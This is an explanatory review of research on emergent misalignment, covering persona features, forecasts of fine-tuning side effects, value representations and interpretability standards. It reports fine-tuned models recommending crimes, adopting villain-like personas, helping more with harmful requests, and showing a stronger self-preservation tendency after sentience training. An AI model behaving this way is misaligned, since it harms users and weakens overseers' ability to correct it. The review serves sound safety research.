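Language models trained to write insecure code can start recommending crimes such as bank robbery, a result called emergent misalignment. On one reading, this shows that the models generalize in an alien way, because a programmer who writes careless code for a month does not start giving such advice. On the other, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah defend in *The Persona Selection Model*, the model has taken on the kind of character who would give a trusting user insecure code.

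The character reading fits the features researchers have found. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests the malice comes from characters people wrote about.

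A competing explanation, that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, can't fully account for the misalignment. Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Li and colleagues reject the character reading, in which fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a villain. Their fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions that resembled the training data, whereas we might expect a villain to give evil answers to all sorts of questions. The researchers did not find this pattern when they used prompts to make models act evil. Training data written as code also caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the same content written as advice. The researchers found no single "evil" direction, and in one model, removing the direction associated with insecure code made a version trained on bad medical advice more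 misaligned.

Other results fit poorly with a stable character. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models permanently. This turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, which few readers would take as a sign of malice in a character. They judged 5.9% of the model's coherent answers to be misaligned.

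The character reading seems to explain the direction of the change better than its extent. It explains why bad advice leads to malice rather than random errors, and why an innocent reason for the same code prevents it, but not why answer length or code formatting should matter so much. Even where the reading is right, the model isn't generalizing as a person in its position would, since writing bad code doesn't make people malicious. But a person could still predict the result from ordinary knowledge of stories, if they thought to ask what kind of character the training data suggested.

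### Forecasts from before fine-tuning

Developers would most like to know what fine-tuning will do before they start it. Li and colleagues tried to predict which questions would draw evil answers after fine-tuning from the original model's activations alone. They averaged its activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test questions was from that average. They then fine-tuned six models on up to four datasets each, for 12 combinations in total. Questions closer to the training data drew more evil answers, and the rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

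The correlation of −0.73 overstates how precise the forecast is. The researchers sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the layer of each network that gave the strongest correlation, although many other layers worked too. In three of the four datasets, questions close to the training data were also more open-ended, which might by itself make an evil answer more likely.

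In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. Their statistical models accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in harmlessness scores, but had to be fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. Both methods help forecast where misalignment will appear in a model, but a developer would first have to suspect that training on insecure code causes misalignment at all.

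### Which traits change together

Hunter and colleagues asked more broadly how training a model to have one trait changes its other traits. They chose 24 traits, such as narcissism, cooperation and a tendency to claim sentience, and tried to instill each one in three models by fine-tuning on 50 examples. They then measured all the side effects and compared several ways of forecasting them.

The table gives the rank correlation between forecasts and results. The last column converts this correlation into the chance of using the forecasts to correctly pick the larger of two side effects, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

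| Basis of the forecast | Correlation | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | 76% |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | 0.35 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait | 0.34 | 62% |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | 61% |
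| The model's own prediction | 0.24 | 58% |

The forecast from human psychology is the most direct test here of whether these models' traits correlate as people's do. The researchers matched each trait to its nearest human equivalent and had Claude estimate the side effects from published findings about human personality. This forecast did better than chance, especially for effects on narcissism and power-seeking. But the average effect of fine-tuning on other traits predicted the side effects much better, even though it ignores which trait the developers are trying to instill. Much of the effect of fine-tuning on these models was the same whichever trait they were learning.

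Some of the failures would matter in practice. Training for cooperation made all three models more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests, and on average it made them less agreeable, although a developer would probably expect it to make them kinder. Across the side effects of cooperation training, the human-based forecast had a correlation of −0.44, so reversing it would have worked better. Training models to claim sentience increased the tendency toward self-preservation in all three.

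However, human correlations may be the wrong thing to copy, because they describe which traits tend to occur in the same people, not how a person's other traits change when one does. The study also ran each combination of model, trait and method only once, and the examples meant to teach one trait may have contained hints of others.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from a complete account. They point out that it doesn't explain why the training method matters. They instilled the same traits by example and by reinforcement learning, and the side effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.42.

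### Comparing values inside a model

None of the forecasts in the table used the model's activations. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations could predict the side effects of training before it began. The study used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The researchers trained four models on 49 of these values in separate runs, one value per run, using two training methods. They then measured how each run changed the model's support for all 66 values.

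Their measure takes account of how much room there was for change. If *a* is the share of test situations in which a model supports a value before training, and *a*′ is the share afterwards, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model supports honesty in 60% of situations. If training it on kindness raises this rate to 70%, the effect is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, because training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. If training lowers the rate to 45%, the effect is −0.15/0.60 = −0.25.

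To forecast these effects, the researchers represented each value as a list of numbers and assumed that training on one value would help similar values most. When they derived the numbers from a written description of the value, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.05 with the results. The best methods used the model's activations as it processed examples of behavior for and against the value, as persona vectors do, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.45. By the same conversion as before, these forecasts would put two effects in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for forecasts based on descriptions.

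No forecast based on similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. The gap between 0.45 and 0.89 is therefore mostly because the forecast doesn't capture how the models generalize.

The near-zero result for descriptions suggests that knowing what two values mean is a poor guide to how training on one will affect the other. But a language program compared the descriptions, and people might have guessed better. Even without activations, forecasts based on examples of behavior were better than those based on descriptions, so part of the improvement came from using examples.

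Persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model would keep to the values it was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted an answer that violated those values into its conversations and checked whether the model returned to the values afterward. Models did so more often when the six values had similar persona vectors (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no clear relationship with how often models returned to them.

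The 0.45 from activations and the 0.71 from training other models come from different traits, models and data, so they don't show which method is better. Forecasting from other models requires training them first, which takes little compute with 50 examples but a lot for a new frontier model. Activations are available before that training, and Liu and colleagues found that different models represented the similarities between values in much the same way. A developer might therefore be able to learn about a large model's values from a small one.

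### Whether an explanation holds on new inputs

An account of a model's internals can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such accounts should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behavior. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. For example, they rate sparse autoencoders as possibly falsifiable and possibly predictive, but not reproducible. They ran no experiments. Their reproducibility rating may be too harsh for the toxic-persona feature, which appeared in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined. But Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature found in chat conversations, which seemed to represent refusing a request, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

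They illustrate the problem with a program that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has masculine and feminine forms. Suppose that every doctor in the training text is a man, and that one unit in the network becomes active before the program chooses the masculine form. The unit might detect doctors or it might detect men, and we can't determine which from the training text. This is again the problem of many rules fitting the same data, but inside the model. The two interpretations lead to different predictions for a sentence in which the doctor is a woman, so a researcher who thinks of testing such a sentence can find out which is right.
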